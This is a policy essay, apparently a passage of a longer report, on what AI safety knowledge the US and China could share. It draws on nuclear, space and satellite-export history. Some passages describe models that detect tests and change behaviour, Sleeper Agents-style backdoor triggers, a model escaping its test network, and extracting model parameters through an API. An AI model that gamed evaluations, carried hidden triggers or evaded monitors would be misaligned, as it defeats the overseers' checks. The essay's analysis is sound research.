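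These ratings are informed judgments, and nobody has measured the risks. They also deliberately leave out benefits, so a riskless exchange would score perfectly even if it were useless. Bucknall and colleagues add that their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

A larger group was more optimistic about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It lists risk evaluations, verification and risk-management standards as work that rivals can share with minimal downside. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, although they had put evaluations among the harder areas.

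Other findings in the same document support more caution. New models have raised the number of flaws that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so a good test of hacking ability is riskier to share than it was in April 2025. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. If details of a test reached the developers of the next model, that model might learn to recognize the test. Both sides therefore have more reason than they did a year earlier to want good tests and to keep the details secret.

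### How one safety technique made models better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard example of capability spillover, the unintended gain in performance that comes from safety work. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to get AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula.

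In a language model it works like this. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts what people will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the original model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

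Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward whatever its human raters prefer, whether or not that relates to safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls RLHF directly dual use, because a developer can use it to instill the values of freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A developer can also use it to make a model more helpful to paying customers.

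In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but wasn't trained on human feedback. On tasks where answers should come only from a supplied text, the trained models invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The same training made the models both more honest and more useful. The small model hadn't learned more facts than GPT-3, and the training lowered scores on some standard tests, but the model was much better at doing what people asked. Later that year OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT.

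OpenAI had published the technique, so an exchange could not have leaked it. Suppose instead that it had been secret in 2021, and that American engineers had explained it to Chinese colleagues as a way to make models more honest. They would have handed over a key step in making a commercial chatbot, even though their description was true.

Grieco's formula from the first section shows how much spillover a deal can absorb. Take again a safety exchange worth 3 to each country, and let China also gain an amount $s$ in capability. The value to Washington is

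$$U = 3 - ks$$

With $k = 1$, the exchange is still worthwhile if $s$ is below 3. If Washington cares twice as much about China pulling ahead, the limit falls to 1.5. These numbers are invented, and $s is very hard to estimate beforehand. For example, few people in 2017 could have said what RLHF would be worth five years later.

RAND describes two less direct ways that safety knowledge can make AI more capable. A company can use a test of hacking ability as training material for hacking. Research into a model's inner workings, done to check that the model is safe, has also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, and American export controls are meant to keep Chinese companies short of them.

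RAND also warns that better safety measures, which it calls "seatbelts and brakes", could encourage Chinese organizations to move faster with AI. An army that trusts its AI more will use it for more things, and a somewhat safer but still unreliable model could do more damage in a missile unit than a worse one that stayed in the laboratory. This objection applies even when no capability leaks. On its own, though, it is too broad, because it would count against almost any safety improvement in any country.

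The usual reply is that China's researchers are good and will find most of these techniques themselves. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models anyone can download, many of the best of them Chinese, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A technique that saved a Chinese company three months would close between a quarter and all of that gap.

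### What the United States told its nuclear rivals

American governments have faced this choice before with devices that stop nuclear weapons from going off by accident or in the wrong hands.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The first ones, from around 1960, were electromechanical locks with short numeric codes. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses, and engineers build them deep into the warhead so that a thief can't get around them.

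An environmental sensing device blocks the firing signal until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a truck, or that a terrorist tries to set off in a garage, should therefore not explode. To design such a device, engineers need to know how the missile flies and how the warhead's circuits work.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared safety technology of this kind with some nuclear states and withheld it from others. He argues that the more complex the technology is, the more trust a transfer requires. A government can share a simple device by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so scientists from both countries have to work together. Each side then risks revealing secrets about its own weapons, a risk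 scientists will take only with people they trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear history to think about AI, draws the same two conditions from Ding's study, the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides.

Ding tested the idea on four cases.

Between 1961 and 1963 the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know how permissive action links (PALs) worked. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described these nuclear warhead locks in a public speech in December 1962. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads.

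The United States did not share its warhead locks with China between 1990 and 1999. By then the locks were part of the warhead's design, and explaining how they worked meant explaining some of that design. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to meet, but they had little shared history and very different levels of knowledge. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was eager to learn but a latecomer in every field of nuclear cooperation, while the United States led in all of them. A joint glossary of terms was still unfinished in 1998. The following year, the Cox Report, a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage, ended the laboratory contacts.

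From 1998 to 2003, Pakistan did not get the locks either. It had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might seize one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that Washington spent almost $100 million on help such as training, helicopters and night-vision goggles but withheld the locks, partly because some officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. According to RAND, the United States also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt surer of controlling them.

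Ding's case of sharing complex technology is US cooperation with Russia from 1994 to 2007. American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992. Under a December 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security, they worked together for more than a decade on problems that neither side could have solved for the other by giving a speech.

A simpler explanation is that Washington shares safety technology when doing so meets little political opposition at home. This would explain why it shared with Russia, which was no longer an enemy in the 1990s, but not with China, which many in Congress distrusted. Ding's theory predicts the same outcomes, so these two cases can't show which explanation is right.

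The Soviet case can at least partly separate political risk from technical complexity as explanations for whether states share safety knowledge. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when helping Moscow look after its nuclear weapons was unpopular. If political risk were all that mattered, the Kennedy administration should have kept quiet. But the disclosure also carried unusually little political risk because the device was simple enough for McNaughton to describe in public, without any American engineer visiting a Soviet laboratory. Complexity probably raises the political risk of sharing, so the two explanations overlap.

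Pakistan's case also gives Ding's argument some support. The law may explain why Washington withheld the locks in particular. Pakistan does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States may not help countries without that status build nuclear weapons, so officials had to ask whether a lock inside a warhead was help of that kind. Hostility at home can't explain the decision, because Pakistan was an American partner after 2001 and Washington was willing to pay for its guards and equipment.

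Trust also depends on politics, because governments have to allow scientists to get to know each other. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has derailed official US-China engagement on nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago. Experts still met there in July 2026, but as an unofficial "Track Two" dialogue.

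Ding's theory is plausible but far from proven, because it rests on only four cases, all of them American decisions. Even so, it is a problem for anyone who uses PALs as a simple precedent for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state wants a rival to lose control of superintelligent AI, so every state has an incentive to share solutions to AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), just as the United States shared information about PALs. That incentive is real, but the PAL that Washington described to Moscow was an early, simple one, and an alignment technique might be more like RLHF. If so, sharing it would require close contact and could also improve the rival's models.

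### The recipient's fear of a backdoor

The recipient, like the leading state, may have reasons to refuse sharing. Sanger and Broad reported that Pakistani officials suspected any American technology in their warheads would contain a secret "kill switch" that let the United States turn the weapons off.

China has similar suspicions about American AI hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Beijing worries about a product that Chinese companies were eager to buy, it will scrutinize a free safety tool from the American government even more closely.

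AI makes the fear of hidden sabotage harder to settle. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A Chinese agency that received an American model to monitor its own systems could not be sure the model had no such trigger.

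Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing joint verification tools in the open, with published code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This approach suits software that people can read, but it is much less convincing for a trained model, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.

### From incident reports to training methods

Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology gives a rough order for what the United States and China might exchange, from ideas that fit on a page to techniques so tied to a particular model that they make little sense without it.

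An incident report can reveal to a rival what a country's AI models can do. If Washington warned Beijing that an unreleased model had escaped from its test network, Beijing would also learn that an American company had a model capable of escaping. Reporting a software flaw is riskier, because the rival could use the report to mount an attack until someone repairs the flaw. Even so, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for cooperation on shared cyber weaknesses and on agreed procedures for a crisis.

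RAND considers incident reporting one of the safer subjects and thinks the United States could learn from China about it. All three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of reporting, so Chinese officials have practical experience that American ones lack. The incident alert channel could build on that experience, but as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

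Evaluation protocols set out what to test, when to test it, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A rival would learn from them which dangers American companies take seriously and which ones they don't check for. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would mainly involve these protocols. He also expected it to cover practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com.

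How much a protocol reveals depends on how detailed it is. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluation reports to record the model's version, the test environment, the success criteria and the procedure for getting the model's best performance. Two governments could agree on this template without sharing completed reports, which would include any tricks the testers used to improve performance, such as telling the model to "think step by step".

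Dangerous-capability test data consists of the test's questions, tasks and correct answers. A rival with this data would learn the answers, some of which are dangerous in themselves, and would gain a way to measure its progress in building the ability that the test is meant to catch. It could also train a model on the questions, making the test useless.

Developers can reduce the problem by sharing substitute tests. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what weapons require, after removing the most sensitive material. Because such substitutes measure the danger only indirectly, they are safe to share but are weaker tests. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early work on secure environments in which one side can run a test without seeing the other's data.

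Monitoring tools watch a model as it works and stop it, or call a human, when it does something suspicious. A rival with access to these tools would learn which behavior American companies look for and could work out what they miss, which would help Chinese hackers misuse an American model. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on assessing such tools carries less risk than joint testing of the models themselves. Installing a tool is riskier than assessing it, because engineers have to fit it to a particular model and see what that model does all day. A good monitor also lets a company hand over more work to AI agents, so it has commercial and military value.

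Training methods change the model itself. A rival would learn the methods and, through long contact, the tacit knowledge of which data to use, which settings work, and which promising ideas failed. Knowing what failed can save a laboratory months, and a government could not review that knowledge beforehand because it would not be in any document.

But some training methods mostly take abilities away. Developers can filter documents about weapons out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. The Singapore Consensus describes this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a developer has released a model's weights. A Chinese company that adopted it would gain little capability, and Americans would be safer because anyone can download the company's models. The list of what to filter is sensitive, since a weapons program could use it to find useful documents.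 The two sides could share the method and each write their own list.

### Easy to defend, or useful

The safety knowledge that is easiest to defend sharing is often the least useful technically, though there are exceptions like data filtering. A president can defend sharing an incident report because it only describes what happened, but it arrives after the accident. Sharing a training method might have prevented the accident, but that is also what a senator could most plausibly call a gift to China.

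The knowledge that is safe to share can be quite modest. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the longest-running unofficial dialogue, twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Their most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The weapons laboratories of the 1990s did not produce one, and a shared vocabulary could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis. But a glossary does not make any model safer, and according to the essay, no mechanism carries the definitions into the work of the American standards agency.

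Verification research is a partial exception to the dilemma, since sharing it would do little to strengthen the rival and any serious agreement would need it. But its value is mostly in the future, because the two governments have so far made very few promises that anyone could check.

If Ding is right, sharing the more useful safety knowledge also requires preparation. RAND argues that American and Chinese specialists should meet now, even if they exchange nothing sensitive, because trust takes years to build and a government can't create it on demand once a crisis has begun. Such meetings cost little but are hard to justify, since for a long time their only result is that the participants know each other.

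Washington could avoid some of the trouble by publishing safety techniques for everyone, as McNaughton did with the idea of the lock. Critics then couldn't point to a Chinese recipient, and American export rules generally don't cover published information. But criminals could read it too, companies would have to give up trade secrets, and Beijing would owe nothing in return. Publication also works best for ideas. People still learn the know-how behind a complex technique from those who have it, so a president who wanted China to have it would have to let American engineers work beside Chinese ones for months.

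## Limiting what each side can learn during joint work

Choosing a safe subject is not enough once American engineers work beside Chinese ones, because people leave papers on desks, answer follow-up questions and help colleagues who are stuck. Governments have tried to limit what leaks this way by confining contact to the interface, the few points where the two systems have to fit together, and sealing the equipment behind it. They also send monitors to meetings, vet the staff and approve in advance what those staff may say. A legislature can go further and forbid the work unless officials first certify that it is harmless.

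The best-documented record of how such safeguards perform comes from space programs. Rockets, like AI models, have both civilian and military uses, and the United States has worked on them with the Soviet Union and China.

### Docking with a rival in 1975

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, and for two days their crews visited each other. Each country's space program used some of the same technology as its nuclear missiles, but the two sides' engineers needed little of that technology from each other.

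The two countries had to agree on the docking mechanism, including the ring that guided the two craft into line, the hooks that held them together and the loads these parts had to bear. Each then built its own hardware to the shared specification. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, engineers in Houston worked on the design in spring 1972 with an American contractor and a Soviet working group. The two sides also had to make their radios compatible and connect their control centers.

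The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally carried ordinary air at full pressure, so a cosmonaut who moved directly into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness. The Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz for the mission, and the Americans built a docking module that served as an airlock. Because fire spreads easily in oxygen, everything the cosmonauts took into Apollo needed a safety certificate, including their cameras and clothes.

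Neither side had to explain how it made its engines or guided its missiles. Apart from the new module, both spacecraft flew with only minor modifications, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*. The engineers could check the interface without revealing the rest of the spacecraft. They spent fourteen weeks in 1973 joining and stress-testing development versions of the docking hardware, then tested it again under maximum loads in Houston from July to September 1974, as *The Partnership* records.

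The most vocal critic in Congress, Senator William Proxmire, attacked the mission on safety grounds instead. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, and in 1974 Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station and came home after two days. Proxmire asked NASA for a complete safety review of Soyuz. On July 2, 1975, less than two weeks before launch, he released testimony from a senior CIA official who doubted that the Soviets, who already had a crew in orbit, could control two missions at once.

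Proxmire wanted the United States to learn more about the Soviets, so limiting what they learned did not address his concern. Secrecy that protects a partner's technology also makes it harder to show that the partner is competent. NASA, however, had test results to cite, and its deputy administrator, George Low, reported to the chairman of the House science committee on the talks and his visits to Soviet facilities.

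Apollo-Soyuz was adopted and survived the alarm over Soyuz 15, but it did less for relations between the superpowers. Jenks (2021) describes engineers who hoped a docking system could help bridge the ideological divide. The space agreement behind the mission outlasted a change of president in 1977. Good technical safeguards could not protect it from an unrelated dispute, however, and the Reagan administration let it lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland.

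### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-made satellites. Satellite makers wanted the cheap Chinese launches, but the Long March rockets used for them were closely related to China's intercontinental missiles. *China* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report on the affair, includes a CIA comparison of eleven kinds of technology in the rockets and missiles. Six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

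Two agreements with Beijing, in 1988 and 1993, were supposed to keep American satellite technology separate from Chinese rocket technology. American companies could give Chinese engineers only "form, fit and function" data, which covered how to attach the satellite to the rocket. Americans had to control access to the satellite 24 hours a day. Each manufacturer wrote a plan for protecting its technology, hired private guards and paid for Defense Department monitors, who were supposed to attend every technical meeting.

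On paper this was much like the Apollo-Soyuz interface, but it was carried out less carefully. The Pentagon usually sent only one or two monitors at a time, after a three-day training course, and one launch campaign of a few weeks had five different monitors. A new monitor often didn't know what the previous one had allowed. The guards answered to the satellite company, whose managers wanted to launch on time. One Loral manager repeatedly told a monitor that security was "ninth on my list of priorities". At another launch, guards moved a table out of a security camera's view so one of them could sleep on it.

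The licensing rules left a larger gap in monitoring. The Pentagon had tied its monitoring to State Department licenses, but the Commerce Department had begun to license some satellites itself, so three launches of Hughes satellites, one in 1995 and two in 1996, had no monitors. The official in charge of the monitoring program said he knew of no technology transfer from those launches that had helped Chinese missiles or military satellites.

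### The accident reviews

The worst breaches came after rockets exploded. In January 1995 a Long March rocket destroyed a Hughes satellite, and in February 1996 another destroyed one built by Loral. The companies' insurers would not cover further launches until they knew what had gone wrong, and the Americans had to discuss the rocket to find out.

Hughes worked closely with Chinese engineers for about six months to investigate the 1995 failure, according to the Defense Department. Hughes showed the engineers serious flaws in how they modeled the forces on the rocket's nose cone, and how to improve their calculations of how a rocket and its cargo shake each other in flight. A Commerce Department licensing officer approved the release of the company's report to China without consulting the Defense or State Departments.

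After the 1996 explosion, Chinese investigators traced the fault to a bad solder joint in the guidance system. The insurers insisted on confirmation from outside China, so a Loral engineer led a committee of Western experts to review the finding. The committee met in Palo Alto and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff with no monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee had given China a report before consulting the State Department, but maintained that no significant technology had passed to China.

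According to a US government review, the committee might have helped the Chinese find the true cause sooner. But the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* reports that the review's greatest technical concern was that Chinese engineers had seen "Western diagnostic processes", which could make all their rockets and missiles more reliable. The Chinese already knew about the solder joint, which was a trivial secret. Experienced engineers' methods for finding faults were much more valuable, and no list of approved data about bolts and connectors covered them.

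How much this helped China's missiles is still disputed. A 1997 Pentagon study reportedly concluded that the companies had significantly improved Chinese missile guidance, while CIA analysis at the time found no proliferation concern. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had deployed at the time, and thought help from other foreign sources was probably more important. However, it concluded that the information could improve present and future missiles. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. The reviews may have contributed to this record, but the Chinese were also learning from their own failures.

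### Congress takes back control

Loral told the State and Defense Departments about the review in May 1996, but the affair became a national scandal only in April 1998, when The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. The report came at a bad time for President Clinton, who two months earlier had approved another Loral satellite for China despite a warning from the Justice Department that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had also been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the donations had bought the decision.

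Administration officials told Congress that strict licensing and Pentagon monitoring ruled out any help to Chinese rockets. Witnesses then admitted that some launches had not been monitored and that the Hughes report had been approved. Critics made these lapses in the safeguards part of their case against the officials.

In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved its findings, and the declassified Cox Report came out in May 1999. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had illegally given China information that improved its rockets and would be useful for future missiles. It also widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the wider inquiry helped end the laboratories' contacts with China.

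The companies settled without criminal convictions. Lockheed Martin agreed to penalties of $13 million in 2000 over a separate assessment of a Chinese rocket motor, Loral to $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, to $32 million in 2003. These totals include money the companies spent on their own compliance programs.

In October 1998, before the report or the settlements, Congress moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list, the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment, and took away the president's power to remove them. As a result, even exports to allies fell under weapons rules. A narrower part of the same law dealt with the actual failure by requiring a separate license for any investigation of a launch accident.

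### What the reaction cost

Industry estimates of the annual dollar losses from the weapons rules differ by a factor of roughly three. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, reviews a 2007 government study in which space companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the rules. The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for looser rules, estimated the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 and about 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012).

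The French manufacturer Alcatel advertised a satellite free of parts covered by the American rules, and its market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, The Space Review reported.

Hoffner argues that the story exaggerates the effect of the law. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s bankrupted American satellite operators at about the same time. Industry figures also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often years after the sale, so some of the revenue recorded before the law came from satellites ordered under the old weapons rules. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013, with the rules still in force, it reached 69 percent. The law probably did reduce sales, but the fall in market share is poor evidence of how much.

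The law also sent monitors to the wrong places. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found no noticeable security benefit from treating ordinary satellites as weapons. In Russia, the rules required the manufacturer to guard a special table after the satellite had left it, but did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket.

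The defense act for 2013 gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The ban on sending satellites to China stayed. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, persuaded Congress to attach a broader safeguard to NASA's budget. NASA may not spend its funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law authorizes it. It also may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. It may still work with China on projects that include other countries.

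Congress later added an exception that lets NASA proceed if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that an activity poses no risk of passing China information with implications for national or economic security, and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights violations. A House bill to make the ban permanent would keep this exception. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4360 (119th)*, NASA would have to submit the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days beforehand, with the activity's agenda, participants, place and timing.

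The certification route works for small, well-defined contacts. In 2021 NASA obtained orbital data from China to reduce the risk of their spacecraft colliding at Mars, and it later cleared American researchers to apply for Chinese samples of Moon rock. But *Research Security for America's Future in Space* reports fewer than 50 certifications by May 2026, or little more than three a year, including those for conferences and meetings.

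Universities have had more trouble telling where the boundary is. The House Select Committee on China, which produced that report, found hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have violated the amendment. Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley and select committee chairman Moolenaar had already complained to NASA in February about a paper written only by researchers at Stanford and Chinese institutions. The paper credited NASA for funding and a Chinese university for computing power.

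A shared publication is an imperfect sign that a researcher breached NASA's limits on joint work with China. Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who finishes the work in the United States, then takes a job in China before the paper appears. The paper may list both employers even though no joint work with China took place. The law firm adds that the committee called NASA's guidance clear but listed gray areas that NASA needed to clarify. Universities that falsely certify compliance could face triple damages, so many will probably avoid even permitted contacts.

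The Wolf Amendment has been very durable politically. It has lasted under three presidents, and leaders of the space committees in both chambers of Congress have supported it, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. But it restricts cooperation, allowing it only in narrow cases. China still built its own space station, although nobody can say how much faster it would have moved with NASA's help.

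The ban also applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, and there it covers every subject, including AI. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the White House office had broken the ban by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally restrict diplomacy in this way. The Treasury can talk to China about AI without a certification, but Kratsios's office would need one to run a bilateral exchange.

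A similar rule for frontier AI would be very restrictive if it copied the "no risk" standard. Almost any useful safety exchange carries some risk of capability spillover, so an honest official could seldom certify that there was none. Under a workable rule, the official would certify that the risk was small and worth taking, but would then be open to personal blame if something leaked.

### Testing a model through a narrow interface

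The closest AI equivalent of a docking port is access to a model without access to its weights. A Chinese tester sends questions to an American model and sees the answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Ten thousand answers of 6,000 characters each come to about 60 megabytes, or 0.003 percent of that, which is far too little to contain a copy of the weights.

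A model's answers can pass on some of what it has learned. In the *Alpaca* project (2023), Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford trained a small open model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Generating the examples cost less than $500. The small model followed simple instructions much like the OpenAI model did. It didn't gain all of the larger model's abilities, but if joint testing put no limit on questions, each side could use the answers from the other's model as training data.

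Some interfaces also reveal how the model is built. To choose its next word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score by multiplying a table of weights $W$ by a list of $d$ internal numbers $h$:

$$z = Wh$$

The list of scores $z$ may have 50,000 entries, but it is computed from only $d$ numbers, so it can vary in at most $d$ independent ways. Someone who collects enough of these lists can count the independent ways and learn $d$, the model's internal width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extended this method to recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Showing testers the text without the scores blocks the simplest version of the attack.

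Every such restriction also weakens the test. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who see only a model's answers can miss flaws that its inner workings would reveal. Critics might therefore tell an American senator, correctly, that testers had seen too little of a Chinese model to judge whether it was safe. Proxmire made a similar complaint about Soyuz.

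### Rooms, people and questions

Tests that need deeper access could take place in a secure computing facility. The computers would have no outside connection, visitors would leave their phones at the door, and only the results, recorded on an agreed form, would leave the building. Judging by the satellite launches, the usual arrangement would work better if the guards answered to the government rather than to the company, and if the same technically trained monitors stayed with the project throughout.

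A sealed room can stop files from leaving, but visitors still remember what they saw. A useful technique can be as short as the prompt "Let's think step by step", which searching visitors would not reveal. Monitors can stop a conversation that strays from the approved topics, but only if they recognize a valuable hint. Few government officials could do that in frontier AI, and most of those officials have probably worked for one of the companies.

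Vetting reduces the risk but depends on what people disclose. In 1996 Hughes applied for permission to use a Chinese interpreter without telling the State Department that the interpreter's father was a general who helped run China's missile and satellite programs. The department approved the interpreter and suspended the license two years later. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues note that academics already have to check partners against sanctions lists and look for military links, but that few of the tools for doing this address the risks of a particular technology. Vetting also can't make a Chinese delegate keep secrets from the Chinese government, so American planners should assume that the government will learn whatever the delegate learns.

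Exchanging test protocols without results avoids much of this. Each country runs the agreed test at home on its own models and keeps the scores private. As with the docking specification, the two sides share a standard but build their own equipment. Information is most likely to leak when a test gives a strange result. The Chinese team might ask why, an American engineer might suggest checking how the model was trained, and soon they would be diagnosing the fault together.

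AI safety work is more exposed to this risk than docking was, because much of its purpose is to find out why a system misbehaves. The accident reviews show how quickly people trying to solve a problem can stray from the approved subject. The accident-license rule of 1998 is worth copying. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could run an agreed test freely but would need new permission to investigate a failure.

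Questions also reveal information to both sides, even when the answers are only yes or no. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish among $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities. The side being tested can also learn from what it is asked. If American testers keep asking a Chinese model about one type of power-station controller, their hosts can guess that the Americans are worried about it or have found a flaw in it. The two sides can limit this by fixing the questions beforehand and mixing in some that don't matter, but then the testers can't follow up on surprises.

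A neutral host, such as a laboratory in Singapore, could run the tests so that neither side had to enter the other's facilities. But the host would then hold secrets from both countries, and its staff would be obvious targets for spies from either country or a third. An American company would probably also need an export license to send its model there. Domestic politics can still disrupt cooperation at a neutral site. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs worked together. The Reagan administration withdrew American government support in 1982, though the institute survived.

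### How one breach spreads

Safeguards help officials defend joint work at home even when some information gets through. An official who can produce the approved agenda, the monitor's log and the list of participants is in a much better position at a hearing than one who can only say that the scientists were careful. The log can also clear people of false accusations. The Cox Committee found no witness who could confirm that China had obtained controlled technology through lax security at a launch site. But it noted how hard such transfers are to prove and refused to conclude that none had happened. The companies could not settle the matter because their records were patchy.

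The difficulty is that opponents need only one breach. If each joint workshop has a probability $p$ of a serious leak, and the workshops are independent, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ workshops is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In a hypothetical program where each workshop has a 1 percent risk of causing a scandal, fifty workshops have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one. Cutting the risk per workshop to 0.2 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent. A program can therefore be politically fragile even if every meeting looks safe, and ten useful exchanges may survive better than fifty held mainly to keep a dialogue going.

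The consequences of a breach also depend on who reveals it. The government knew about Loral's review for almost two years before the public did, and by then the controversy was about concealment and campaign money as well as rockets. If officials had reported the breach to Congress in 1996 and closed the gap in the rules for accident reviews themselves, Congress might still have tightened the rules, but it would have had less reason to take control of the whole subject from the president. An AI program could require in advance that officials tell the relevant committees about a leak within days, and name an official who can suspend the workshop where it happened.

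## Moving in small, reciprocal and reversible steps

A government that can suspend one workshop after a leak is safer than one that has to defend or abandon a whole program. Cooperation can also be designed in small steps from the start. Each side makes a limited concession and goes no further unless the other matches it. A president can then tell critics that little is at stake at any one time.

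### Osgood's rules

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the best-known version of this method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked new threats, and he thought one state could reverse it by making a conciliatory move alone and inviting an answer. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, quotes six of his rules for such moves:

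1. Scale the risk. The more fully the opponent responds, the bigger the next step can be.
2. Vary the field and the place, using science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons.
3. Don't let the opponent predict a step before the announcement.
4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you aren't.
5. Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form.
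6. Keep going for a considerable time, even if no answer comes or tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood also insisted that a state keep its ability to retaliate. Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put much more weight on preventing betrayal of the state that moves first.

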